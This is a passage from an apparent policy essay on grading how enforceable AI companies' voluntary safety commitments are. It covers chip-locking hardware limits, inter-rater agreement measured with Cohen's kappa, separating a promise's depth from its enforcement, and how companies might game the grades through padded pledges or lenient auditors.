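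**The hardware limit.** Suppose a company locks 10,000 chips for 90 days so they can't train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even by working with other chips. If the promise covers only those chips and the locking devices work as designed, it scores 3 on every question, because the company can't lift the lock, signed reports reveal tampering, and the enclosure disables the chip before anyone can get around the limit. The scores are conditional, since nobody has built such a device, and they expire after 90 days.

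If the company instead promises not to train a model of that size anywhere, the score for whether it can end or break the promise on its own falls from 3 to 0. The company could train the model on ordinary chips in another building without touching the lock. An employee might report it, and a rival that had locked its own chips in return might refuse to renew, but no law would apply. The promise is still very precise, and its average equals that of OpenAI's internet rule, even though this promise is much easier to get around.

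### Testing whether graders agree

If two careful people give the same commitment very different scores, the grade mostly reflects who did the grading. The usual way to check for this is to have them score many commitments separately and compare the results.

Suppose two graders each score 100 commitments on who would notice a breach, and they agree on 70. Some of that agreement is luck. If each gives a 0 to 45 commitments, a 1 to 35, a 2 to 15 and a 3 to 5, then random scoring in the same proportions would produce agreement on

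0.45² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.35

or 35 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieved:

κ = (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate under a common convention. Agreement in that range would be a respectable start for a new scale, but too low to support fine distinctions between companies.

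The 76 percent agreement in the White House study gives a kappa of about 0.52 if raters would agree half the time by chance. This kappa is slightly lower than the one in the invented example, even though the percentage agreement is higher.

Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 0 and 1 as much as one between 0 and 3. A weighted version counts close scores as partial agreement. With a penalty proportional to the distance between scores, kappa in the example would rise to about 0.67 if all 30 disagreements were by a single point. Graders should choose which version to use before they see the results.

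Kappa can also be low when almost every commitment deserves the same score, even if the graders usually agree. This is likely on the question of who can end or break a voluntary promise. If both graders give a 0 to 90 percent of commitments and a 1 to the rest, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 88 percent, kappa is only 0.33. A report should therefore include the percentage agreement and the spread of scores for each question.

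Rost was the only rater in the six-part assessment and calls independent raters the most important next step. Rost's appendix lists three of the 36 ratings as borderline, and Rost acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that another analyst could reasonably lower two more. Flagging doubtful ratings is useful even without a second rater, because it shows critics which ones to check first.

Discussing the scale can help graders find unclear wording in it, but they should score alone first. Alaga and colleagues warn that people in a group may move towards a leading expert's view instead of the best argument. If the graders rewrite the scale after their discussion, they need to test it on new commitments, since agreement on the old ones no longer proves much.

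Two graders can also agree and both be wrong, for instance because they believed the same press release. A separate check would be to date the grades, leave them unchanged, and see after a few years whether companies dropped or broke low-scoring commitments more often than high-scoring ones.

### Trivial pledges, ambitious pledges and gaming

A company can earn an excellent enforcement grade by promising something it would do anyway. The locked chips are almost an example of this, because 10,000 of them couldn't reach the limit within 90 days on their own. The lock matters only because it keeps them from being used in a larger group.

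This objection is correct, and rewording the four questions would not answer it, because a promise's depth is distinct from its enforcement. A grader can rate depth separately, using the company's past conduct as a rough guide to what it would have done anyway. Combining the two in one number would hide whether a middling result came from a demanding promise that nobody enforces or an easy one that the company can't escape. Enforcement grades are most useful for comparing commitments on the same subject, such as two companies' promises about releasing models that fail a biology test.

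The opposite worry is that public grades will discourage ambitious promises. A company might publish a difficult goal in good faith, get a 0 for enforcement, and conclude that it would have looked better saying nothing. This could do harm, because even a weak promise can change what a company does. Anthropic credits its old pause promise with leading it to build better filters.

Graders can reduce the harm by not grading statements that companies openly label as goals. They can also check whether a promise is possible to keep. Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether the necessary technology exists and whether anyone has done something similar. Readers need to know when a company has promised security that nobody knows how to build, even if the penalties for breaking that promise are strong.

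Companies may also fear binding themselves to a test that turns out to be bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for AI medical devices. A device's maker can agree with the agency in advance on the changes it may make without new approval, and any other change goes back to the agency. Rost thinks frontier companies' safety policies could work similarly. A company could then replace a faulty question in T without permission but would need an outsider's approval to lower the pass mark. That would earn a 2 for who can end the commitment, while letting the company correct mistakes. Some companies would probably still promise less, and a grader should count that as a drawback.

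Finally, companies may game the grades. The easiest way is to pad a document with trivial promises. Suppose a company has five important commitments with an average score of 1.0. If it adds 20 easy ones that average 2.5, its overall average rises to 2.2 without any change to the original five. The grader can prevent this by choosing the subjects in advance, such as weight security and release decisions, and reporting each one separately. If a company has promised nothing on a subject, the report should leave that subject blank.

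A company could also hire a lenient auditor to raise its notice score. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to set their own measures rather than confirm the company's, and to protect their criteria against gaming. An enforcement grader can't keep the whole scale secret, because then nobody could reproduce the scores, but it can withhold which releases or records an auditor will sample.

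The grades should encourage some attempts to raise a score. If a company hires a demanding auditor only to get a 2 instead of a 1, the auditor can still catch a breach.
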